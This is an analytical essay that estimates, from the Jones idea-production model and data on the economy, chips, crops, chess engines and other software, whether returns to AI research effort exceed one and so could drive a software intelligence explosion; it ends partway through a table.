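# Do the returns to AI research effort exceed one? Estimating the probability from a prior and weak evidence

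## What does it mean for returns to research effort to exceed one?

In the economics of innovation, returns to research effort, usually written r, measure how much a technology improves as research on it accumulates. Suppose a field doubles the total research it has ever done. If its technology becomes twice as good, r is one. If the technology becomes four times as good, it has doubled twice and r is two. If it becomes only about 1.4 times as good, r is a half. Economists have estimated r for computer chips, crops, medicines and whole national economies.

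The figure matters for AI because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Better systems could do more research, which would produce still better systems. I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Some of the gain could come from better chips, but new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Better software (algorithms, training methods, data and code) can be used in research almost immediately, which is why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software. A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed.

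In the simplest model, that can happen if and only if doubling all the research people have ever done on AI software would more than double software efficiency. Software efficiency doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of performance, so the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

A toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates why "more than double" is the dividing line. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Ideas have become harder to find, though, and the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers finish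 in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce grows, because the work per doubling triples while the workforce only doubles. Progress speeds up if the second doubling takes three papers instead of six and the work per doubling keeps growing by half each time. Two researchers then finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

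### The Jones model

The equation behind most of this literature comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting the equation to data, write it as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the level of the technology. For AI software, A is software efficiency. The growth rate is measured in log points, which are units of the natural logarithm, so 0.69 log points a year is one doubling a year. I is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers, the budget or the number of tests. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units and the overall pace.

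λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace responds to more research input at one moment. With λ at one, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ at a half they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

β (beta) measures how fast further progress gets harder as A rises. If β is one, then each time efficiency doubles, the same research input yields half the growth rate it did before. The name for this is the fishing-out effect, and AI research has clear examples of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions the removal of duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and the correction of the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Each was a large, cheap gain, and nobody can collect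 it a second time.

The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. A few lines of algebra connect this ratio to the plain statement about doubling. Multiply both sides of the equation by A^β, and A no longer appears on the right. Then add up both sides over time:

A(end)^β − A(start)^β = β · θ · (the sum of I^λ over the period)

So the increase in A^β is proportional to cumulative research effort, after a discount for duplication. In the simplest case, λ = 1 and there is no discount. Once A is far above its starting level, the starting term hardly matters, and A^β is proportional to cumulative effort. A is then proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, which equals r in this case. Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^r, which is r doublings.

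When λ is below one, the same result also requires research input to have grown at a steady percentage rate. The discounted sum then grows as cumulative effort to the power λ, so A grows as cumulative effort to the power λ/β, which is r. In a field whose research input has fluctuated, "doublings of output per doubling of cumulative effort" only approximates λ/β.

### Where the threshold comes from

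An r of one is a threshold only when A feeds back into I. While people do the research, a field can have r well above one and still advance at a steady pace, because a better product does not create more researchers.

Assume that AI systems do all the research and that the hardware is fixed. Then the number of AI researchers at work is proportional to software efficiency:

I = c · A

where c is a constant that depends on how much hardware there is. Put this into the Jones equation. I^λ becomes c^λ · A^λ, and the two powers of A combine:

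growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises, so progress speeds up because of its own results. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A drops out and growth continues at a constant percentage rate. Since β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to λ/β > 1, which is r > 1. Chan and colleagues give this derivation, as does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and slowing cases.

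Notation varies between authors. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one exactly when λ/β does but otherwise takes different values. More important, the derivation treats research labour as the only input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition changes if experiments also need computing power that labour cannot easily replace.

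The same formula gives the length of each doubling. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows the doubling times when λ is one and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Months to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |
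| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |

If r is 0.5, progress never stops, but efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, reaching 11 times its starting level after ten years. If r is one, efficiency doubles every year and grows about a thousandfold over the same period.

With r at two, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so the lengths form a geometric series with a finite sum of 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Ten doublings are complete by month 40, and the equation implies an unlimited number of further doublings in the remaining five or six weeks.

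How sharply progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. If r is still two but λ is a half, then β is a quarter. The doublings then take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the series converges near 75 months instead of 41. Heavy duplication of work, which means a low λ, also makes the slowdown gentler when r is below one. Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with λ − β at 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress is more than ten times faster after about 17 months.

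### Why the fast case stops

Month 41 is not a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, and the usual view is that the equation stops fitting before then. One reason is that A probably has a ceiling. A given piece of thinking must require some minimum amount of computing power, so a curve that looks explosive at first will flatten as it nears that limit.

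Ord's other reason is that feedback takes time. The Jones equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement contributed to research the moment it was discovered. In practice a new system must be trained and tested before it can contribute, and Chan and colleagues note that the training runs of leading models can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite. Growth may still be faster than exponential, since each cycle can multiply A by more than the last, but there is no vertical asymptote. An r above one therefore means that progress accelerates for as long as r stays above one and the rest of the model holds, which could be a short time or a very long one.

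### Speed-ups and returns

A burst of faster progress is separate from high returns, though people often take it as a sign of them. People also confuse both with a third quantity, λ.

λ describes a single moment. If a laboratory doubles its research staff tomorrow, λ tells how much faster it will move tomorrow. r describes the long run, after the easier ideas have gone, and depends on β as well. A field can have a λ of one, with no duplication at all, and an r of a half.

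Adding AI researchers would speed up progress whatever the value of r, because multiplying research input by a factor N immediately multiplies the growth rate by N^λ. N could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones, which may be too optimistic. Forethought notes that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

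Even a modest jump in the number of AI researchers can make low returns look high. If the table's row for r at 0.5 started with ten times as many researchers, and λ were one, each doubling would take a tenth as long. The first five would take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months. The 32-fold gain would therefore take 37 months, close to the 34 months in the row for r at two. An observer who saw only these totals could hardly tell the two cases apart. The sixth doubling would distinguish them, since it would take 38 months with r at 0.5 and about two months with r at two.

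Progress can therefore be fast even with r below one. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, to what leading AI systems now gain each year from software, hardware and spending combined. Progress at that rate matters to anyone worried about how quickly AI might change after automation, whether or not it counts as an explosion.

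By the same reasoning, the fact that AI helps to build AI doesn't determine r. Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Such a change raises I, or the part of I that responds to A, but is not evidence about β, the rate at which the next improvement gets harder. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion includes this distinction. It requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion as A rises without limit, which excludes a temporary surge.

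### Returns now and returns later

Researchers often say that r is "currently" above or below one, but any estimate of r describes a past period in which people did the research and the stock of hardware grew. The threshold concerns a future in which AI systems do the research on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

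The Jones model treats λ and β as constants, but they cannot stay constant forever. At the physical limit of what a given stock of hardware can do, no amount of research improves the software, and r is zero, so r must fall below one at some point before then. How far off that point is remains a matter of judgement. Forethought argues that the limit is unlikely to be just above the first systems able to do all AI research. It reasons that humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible, and that such systems will probably have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses on the way to adulthood. This is a fair argument that there is room for improvement, but it gives little indication of how quickly r declines as software approaches the limit. Forethought does infer that the sooner full automation comes,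 the less time r will have had to fall, and the more likely it is to be above one when automation arrives.

Progress stops accelerating if r falls below one. In the row for r at two, software improves 16-fold at a quickening pace by the fourth doubling, in month 31. If r then drops to 0.5 while the pace at that moment carries over, the next three doublings take about 5, 10 and 20 months instead of 3, 2.1 and 1.5. The value of r at the start of automation therefore determines only whether progress accelerates at first. How long the acceleration lasts depends on how r changes afterwards, for which no historical series exists.

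### Reading r off two growth rates

Estimating λ and β separately requires a long series of data. Erdil and colleagues count three unknowns in the Jones equation (λ, β and θ) and conclude that estimating them takes at least four measurements of A, even without noise. Many fields have only an average rate of improvement over some period. Researchers can use a shortcut in these fields, and most published estimates of r are based on it or on a refinement of it.

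Suppose that A has been growing at a constant percentage rate. The left-hand side of the Jones equation is then constant, so the right-hand side, θ · A^(−β) · I^λ, must be constant too. That can only be so if the rise in I^λ exactly cancels the fall in A^(−β). Write g_A for the growth rate of output and g_I for the growth rate of research input. The cancellation requires

λ · g_I = β · g_A

and therefore

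r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, g_A is 0.69 log points a year, g_I is 0.35, and r is two. The definition in terms of cumulative effort gives the same result. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so in two years it doubles once while efficiency doubles twice.

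The shortcut can fail when growth is not steady. If a field has a constant number of researchers and an r of one, its technology still improves by a fixed amount each year, so g_A is positive while g_I is zero, and the ratio is infinite. A sudden hiring boom temporarily pushes the ratio below the true r, because input growth jumps at once while output growth takes years to catch up. Erdil and colleagues show that the method also works outside a steady state if research input keeps rising and λ is large, but that it can mislead when λ is small. The estimate is just as sensitive to what is counted as research input. Defining a young field too narrowly usually makes input appear to grow very fast, because the count starts from almost nobody. If measured input growth is twice the true figure, the estimate of r is half its true value.

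## What returns have been measured in other fields?

Most of what economists know about r outside AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In it, Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate, as many models of economic growth assume. They studied the US economy, computer chips, four crops, several diseases and a large sample of listed companies. In almost every case, the same rate of improvement took more and more researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

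### How the study measured input and output

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people researching it. In the Jones model with λ set to one, research productivity equals θ · A^(−β), so it falls by β per cent whenever A rises by one per cent. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A therefore gives β, and r is 1/β. Transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year, so β is about 0.2 and r is about 5.

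If growth is steady, setting λ to one does not affect the ratio of λ to β. For example, if the true λ is a half, the true β is also half the published value.

Head counts of researchers rarely exist for a single technology, so the study divides research budgets by the average earnings of college graduates to calculate how many researchers the money could have hired. For the US economy, the budget is investment in "intellectual property products", a line in the national accounts that is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the growth of labour and capital does not explain. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, the number of researchers calculated this way rose 23-fold while TFP growth declined, so research productivity fell 41-fold.

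For chips, the research input comes from the budgets of more than 35 companies, with conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba weighted by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. For crops, output is yield per acre planted. The narrower measure of crop research covers work on the biological efficiency of seeds, and the broader one adds work on crop protection.

The 2017 working-paper version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) lists β for each case. The table adds r, which is 1/β. Where a cell has two figures, they correspond to the two counts of crop research.

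| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Chips (transistor count) | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 / −6.2 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 / −4.4 | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 / −3.3 | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 / +1.3 | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.40 / none |
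| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed companies, by market value | three decades | −9.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed companies, by employment | three decades | −14.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | none | none |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7 to −7.2 | none | none |

For the US economy the published article has a slightly lower β, about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32.

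The highest r in the table is about 35 times the lowest. Doubling cumulative research raised the transistor count 32-fold and corn yields by about a tenth. Research productivity can fall quickly even in a field with high returns. In chips it fell faster than in the economy as a whole, because demand for better chips drew in researchers faster than anywhere else, and they used up the easier ideas sooner. On the wider count of research, β for cotton is negative, so cotton has no r. If that count is right, progress in cotton yields became easier over those forty years.

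### Why medicine has no figure

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because their medical output is not a percentage growth rate. They count new drugs approved, or years of life saved by lower death rates from a disease, and the value of β would depend on the units. Research effort on new drugs grew by about 6 per cent a year while the number of approvals showed little trend, so approvals per researcher clearly fell. Expressing that fall in terms of doublings of output would require first choosing which quantity has to double.

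The same problem affects the fields that do have a figure. Suppose an engineer measured chips by how many transistors fit along one edge instead of on the surface. Four times as many on the surface is only twice as many along the edge, so the engineer would record half as many doublings and an r of 2.5. In the online appendix to the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) also measure the chip industry by its TFP, which gives a β of 0.3 and an r of about 3.3.

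Because of the feedback loop, the relevant measure of progress in AI software is how many AI researchers the same hardware can run. TFP is the closest match in the table, because when it doubles, the economy needs half the labour and capital for the same output. A doubled crop yield saves land but not necessarily anything else. The figures for other fields are therefore not strictly comparable with r for AI software, and the difference between, say, 0.14 and 5 partly reflects what people chose to measure.

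Research productivity in cancer rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find at first and harder later. If so, an estimate from a field's early years may be a poor guide to its later ones.

### The US economy, estimated again

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US economic data with other methods. Total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, and the research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 0.27.

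They then fitted a version of the Jones equation in which progress has a random component, using maximum likelihood to find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. The best fit has λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, so r is about 0.25. To see how much chance could have affected the result, they repeated the estimate on 100 artificial data sets (bootstrapping). Six runs produced a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those runs, the standard error of r is 0.056, small enough to place r far below one.

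This precision is conditional, however, because TFP and research input both climbed fairly smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series rise together, we can estimate the ratio of their growth rates from them but very little else. A λ of one with a β of four would produce much the same history as a λ of two with a β of eight. Only the years in which one series departs from the common trend help to separate the two parameters, and there are few of them. Under the rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues use, the effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05, so the 67 yearly figures count as about three independent observations.

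Erdil and colleagues had too little evidence to establish that the research input affects TFP. Their test of whether λ differs from zero has a p-value of 0.13, so if research had no effect, chance alone would produce a fit at least this good about 13 per cent of the time. The bootstrap suggests about 6 per cent, and both figures are above the conventional cut-off of 5 per cent. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the growing number of researchers has driven US productivity must have independent reasons for thinking so.

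People do have such reasons, since it would be strange if half a century of industrial research had contributed nothing. A test with three effective observations would also probably miss a real effect, so a p-value of 0.13 is little evidence that research does not matter. But without a good fit, we have less assurance that spending on intellectual property is the right input for explaining TFP, and the standard error of 0.056 was calculated on the assumption that it is.

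### Criticism of the measures

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, raise several objections to the study, including one to its definition of an "idea". Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. Under this definition, the study finds that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. The study keeps the percentage definition for crops, even though yields grew roughly in a straight line, but switches to a linear one for life expectancy. Guzey and colleagues infer that the results for different fields cannot support a common conclusion about ideas.

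This objection applies more to the study's title than to its estimates of r. The working paper accepts the point about definitions and says a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The value of r does not depend on how an idea is defined. In Guzey and colleagues' figures for chips, the transistor count rose about 1.16 million-fold, or 20 doublings, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. The ratio is 4.8 under either definition, almost the same as the 5 in the table. The objection matters more for the estimates in medicine, because the dispute there is about what A should be.

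Their criticism of the research input is more serious for r. They argue that the result for Moore's law is not robust because, in Erdil and colleagues' summary, reasonable changes to the input measure would alter it. Lecture slides by Bui (2025) reproduce the study's alternative measures for chips, which show research productivity declining by between 4.8 and 13.6 per cent a year. With output growing at 35 per cent a year, those rates correspond to an r of about 7.3 and 2.6. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly three, but every version is well above one. For r to equal one, the research input for chips would have had to grow by 35 per cent a year for four decades.

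Guzey and colleagues print a reply by Bloom and colleagues alongside their own essay. The article's online appendix also partly answers the essay, with checks that use other inputs. A count of US researchers follows nearly the same path as the spending series. Counts that include other rich countries, or China and Russia as well, give at least as large a fall in research productivity. The average graduate may also have become less able as more people attend college. To allow for this, the appendix lets researchers' wages rise one percentage point a year faster, which lowers β for the US economy to 2.5 and raises r to 0.4.

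The output measure, total factor productivity (TFP), is also unreliable. Guzey and colleagues argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. Erdil and colleagues are more sympathetic to using it, but show that the results can be fragile. TFP growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so it includes any errors in measuring output or inputs. For China after 1978, Bosworth and Collins put TFP growth at 3.6 per cent a year, while figures from Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer imply growth close to zero, mainly because the two teams used different series for national income. An estimate of r for China could therefore be sizeable or zero depending on the series used. US statistics are less controversial, and even if they missed half of all true productivity growth, r for the US economy would be only about 0.55.

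### What other studies add

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the company-level analysis with three decades of data from China and Germany and found the same decline. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reports a conflicting result for American manufacturing. It uses detailed US Census Bureau data on individual firms from 1976 to 2018, and finds that a given percentage increase in a firm's research raised its productivity by much more at the end of the period than at the start. A firm's response to its own research differs from r for a whole technology, since rivals also learn from its discoveries. Still, the finding casts doubt on the view that falling research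 productivity is settled, and on the Jones model's assumption that λ and β stay constant for decades.

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, address λ and β separately. According to Erdil and colleagues, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found that the returns to a larger stock of existing ideas diminish only weakly. Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to more research input, as if researchers were getting in one another's way. In the Jones model, these findings suggest a small β and a λ well below one.

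Even if λ and β are both small, their ratio r could be above or below one. If β were 0.3, r would be 1.3 with a λ of 0.4 but 0.7 with a λ of 0.2. The studies behind the averages also measure output differently, some by patents and some by TFP, so dividing an average λ from one set of studies by an average β from another may not give the r of any real field. The meta-analyses do cast doubt on the habit of setting λ to one.

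### Which fields does AI software resemble?

A starting estimate for AI depends on which of these fields we choose as the reference class, or set of comparable cases. The US economy would suggest an r of about 0.3 and chips an r of about 5, so the choice can determine whether the estimate exceeds one before we consider any evidence from AI.

The argument for using the whole economy as a comparison is that nobody picked it for its success. It includes research that failed and industries that stalled, as well as the invention of entirely new products, which a study of one technology leaves out. Bloom and colleagues turned to aggregate data because returns might fall within steam power, and then within electric power, yet hold up overall as new fields open. AI research has also moved from one method to another when the old one stopped producing gains, so a measure that allows for replacement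 has some relevance.

One argument against applying the economy-wide estimate to AI is that TFP also changes for reasons other than research, such as when workers move to better-run firms or a recession leaves factories idle. Most of the economy also consists of services that improve slowly however much research is done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues expect β to differ greatly between products, and mention the speed of aircraft and education as cases where it may be large. The average is therefore weak evidence about any one product, especially AI software, which does not look typical.

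AI software is compared with chips because both have improved quickly. In the growth models that Bloom and colleagues favour, technologies that improve quickly tend to have a small β, so AI software probably has a small β too. But enough research effort can also make a field improve quickly when its returns are modest, which weakens the inference. Chips have a high r because output grew five times as fast as input. If input had also grown by 35 per cent a year, the transistor count would have risen just as fast, but r would have been one. Using AI's rapid efficiency growth to class it with the fast technologies, and then again as evidence for a high r, would also count the same fact twice.

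Technologies that improve quickly are also over-represented among the fields with data. An estimate needs a consistent record of output over decades, and people tend to keep such records for things that are improving. Airliner speed, for example, is missing from the table. It has barely changed since the 1960s despite continued aerospace research, which would imply an r near zero. Bloom and colleagues say they chose cases by whether they could find matching series for output and input. They gave up on the price of artificial light, which has fallen enormously, because they could not add up the research on generators, bulbs and LEDs behind it.

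The company data have a similar filter. The main sample includes a company in a given decade only if its sales, or whichever measure is in use, grew during that decade. Leaving out shrinking companies raises average growth, which tends to raise r. This is one reason to distrust the values near one in the table.

Guzey and colleagues describe another selection effect, in how fields are defined. An economist a century ago would have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, with no way of knowing that transistors would replace them. Transistors became a field worth measuring because they succeeded. AI software has likewise attracted attention because it succeeded, so a fair reference class would include technologies that looked promising at a similar stage and then stopped improving. No one has assembled such a list, and correcting for its absence would lower the starting estimate by an unknown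 amount.

Epoch AI argues that software is the closest proxy for AI research. People improve a chess engine or a scheduling program in much the same way they improve AI training code, by writing changes and testing them on computers, without having to build a factory or wait for a growing season. Output is also often measured in the right unit, the computing power needed for a fixed task. Epoch AI's estimates of the returns for software are near one or somewhat above it, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy.

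Software is the best of the candidates because both the work and the unit match. But it includes only a handful of fields, most of the data are poor, and the selection problem still applies. Epoch AI also points out a bias specific to software. Software improved during decades when hardware was improving just as fast, and faster machines let programmers try methods that had been too slow. If an estimate counts only programmers or tests as inputs, it includes some of hardware's contribution in their returns. Even an r that is accurate for past software may therefore be too high when hardware is held fixed.

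## What do chess engines and other software show?

Stockfish, a free chess program, has better records of its research than any other software yet studied in this way. Its code is public, and anyone can propose a change. Volunteers lend their computers to a testing network called Fishtest, which plays large numbers of games between the current version and the changed one. Fishtest logs every test, and the developers regularly measure how much the program has improved. Erdil and colleagues therefore had daily figures for research input from 2013 onwards and 255 measurements of output. For most other software, they could find only one average growth rate for a period of years.

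### From rating points to efficiency

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead can expect to take about 64 per cent of the points in a match. Elo is not a measure of efficiency, but a chess engine also plays better when it has longer to think, so a better program and a faster computer are partly interchangeable. Erdil and colleagues convert a rating gain of ΔE into the speed-up that would have produced the same gain:

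efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 143)

With this formula, each gain of 100 Elo points is worth about a doubling of efficiency. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the formula's constant. According to the Stockfish 14 announcement, the engine gained about 80 Elo points a year over five years, which converts to 0.56 log points of efficiency a year. That is close to the 55 per cent a year that Erdil and colleagues calculate for the whole period.

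The research input is the number of tests completed each day, averaged over the previous 30 days. Nobody records how many hours the volunteers work, and a list of contributors would count someone who fixed a typo the same as someone who worked every evening for years. A test at least corresponds to one idea that somebody thought worth trying, plus the computing power to try it. But the count still gives equal weight to a small change to one number and a new search method.

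### What the fit found

The number of tests grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4, which would put chess far above the threshold.

The full fit gives a very different answer. Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood, as they had for the US economy, but here they had to account for a sudden jump in August 2020, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network instead of rules written by experts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of about 90 Elo from this change, nearly a doubling of efficiency by the formula above. The jump would have distorted the estimates of λ and β if the model had allowed only small, normally distributed fluctuations around the trend, so Erdil and colleagues chose a random component that permits occasional large upward jumps. Jumps as big as the one in 2020 were still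 uncommon in their simulations.

They found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error of r, estimated from 100 artificial data sets, is 0.15. The estimate of r is a little over one standard error below one, and a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1, so chess is weak evidence that r is below one.

The two exponents mean that doubling the number of tests made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that each doubling of efficiency cut the growth rate from a given number of tests by 28 per cent. If AI research had the same exponents and AI systems did all of it on fixed hardware, each doubling would take only 6 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the tenth would take about 20 months, and by the end of it efficiency would have risen a thousandfold. Progress would be slowing down, but for a long time it would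 look much like steady growth.

The shortcut of taking the ratio of growth rates gave a figure almost three times too high because Stockfish was not growing steadily. With an r of 0.83, input growth of 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. The rest of the 55 per cent came from gains that were available early on, which Stockfish would have made even with a constant number of tests. Using the ratio means attributing the whole 55 per cent to the increase in testing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still applies this ratio to AI, assuming steady growth.

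The chess data also pass a test that the US economic data failed. Input and output did not rise in step, so the fit can separate λ from β and show whether testing affected progress. If testing had no effect, a fit this good would occur by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times more probable under the model with a free λ than under one that fixed λ at zero. They chose 80 per cent so that the data used for fitting would include the jump of 2020.

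Erdil and colleagues call this evidence weaker than they would like, because the number of tests may depend on progress. Volunteers may submit more patches when the engine is improving quickly and lose interest when it stalls. Some of the estimated effect of testing on progress would then really be an effect of progress on testing. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes the input and affects the output in no other way, but Erdil and colleagues could not find one for Stockfish.

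### How firm is the estimate for chess?

The standard error of 0.15 covers only random variation, not structural error. The largest source of structural error is probably the constant of 143, because r is inversely proportional to it in the fitted equation. If a doubling of speed is worth half as many rating points as the formula assumes, the recorded rating gains amount to twice as many doublings, and r is twice as high.

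*Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, shows that the exchange rate between speed and rating varies. A 1 per cent speed-up adds 1.43 points in games of about a minute per side, which is where the figure of 143 comes from, and 2.10 points in games of about ten seconds per side. Larger amounts of extra time add fewer points per doubling. The table shows what r would be if each exchange rate had applied throughout the record.

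| Measurement | Elo per doubling of thinking time | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speed-ups, ten-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Small speed-ups, one-minute games (used in the study) | 99 | 0.83 |
| Eight times as long to think, one-minute games, older version | 73 | 1.1 |
| Stockfish 14 with four times as long as Stockfish 17, one-minute games | 38 | 2.2 |

The bottom row is too extreme to apply to the whole period, because it comes from recent versions that gain little from extra time. But the gain from extra time has fallen. In very fast games, Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from a 20 per cent time advantage, while Stockfish 15 gained only about 25. A fixed exchange rate between points and time therefore undercounts recent efficiency gains relative to early ones. This makes progress appear to have slowed more than it did, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of r is too low.

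The size of the gain also depends on the task, so no single number describes how much more efficient the program became. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in the ten-second games and about 16 times as long in the one-minute games. The rating gap between the two versions was 164 points with one set of opening positions and 72 with another, both in the one-minute games.

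The measure of research input, by contrast, probably makes the estimate of r too high. Fishtest counted only the Stockfish project's own tests, but Stockfish also benefited from outside work. Other programmers developed its neural network method, first for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish 14 was trained partly on billions of positions evaluated by a rival program, Leela Chess Zero, and the Stockfish 18 announcement mentions more than 100 billion such positions. If this outside help grew faster than the number of tests, so did the true research input, and r is lower than 0.83.

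No one can calculate how far these errors cancel. The conversion alone could move r from roughly a half to above one, so the chess estimate is better evidence that r is near one than that it is below one.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. SAT solvers determine whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula, a problem that arises in checking chip designs. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Computer vision programs recognise what is in an image. Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error.

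For each field they had one figure for output, the average time efficiency took to double. For input, they used OpenAlex, a database of academic work, to count the people who had published papers on the subject. The table's figures for growth in the number of authors are calculated from the doubling time and the simple ratio.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors, log points a year | r from simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
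|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

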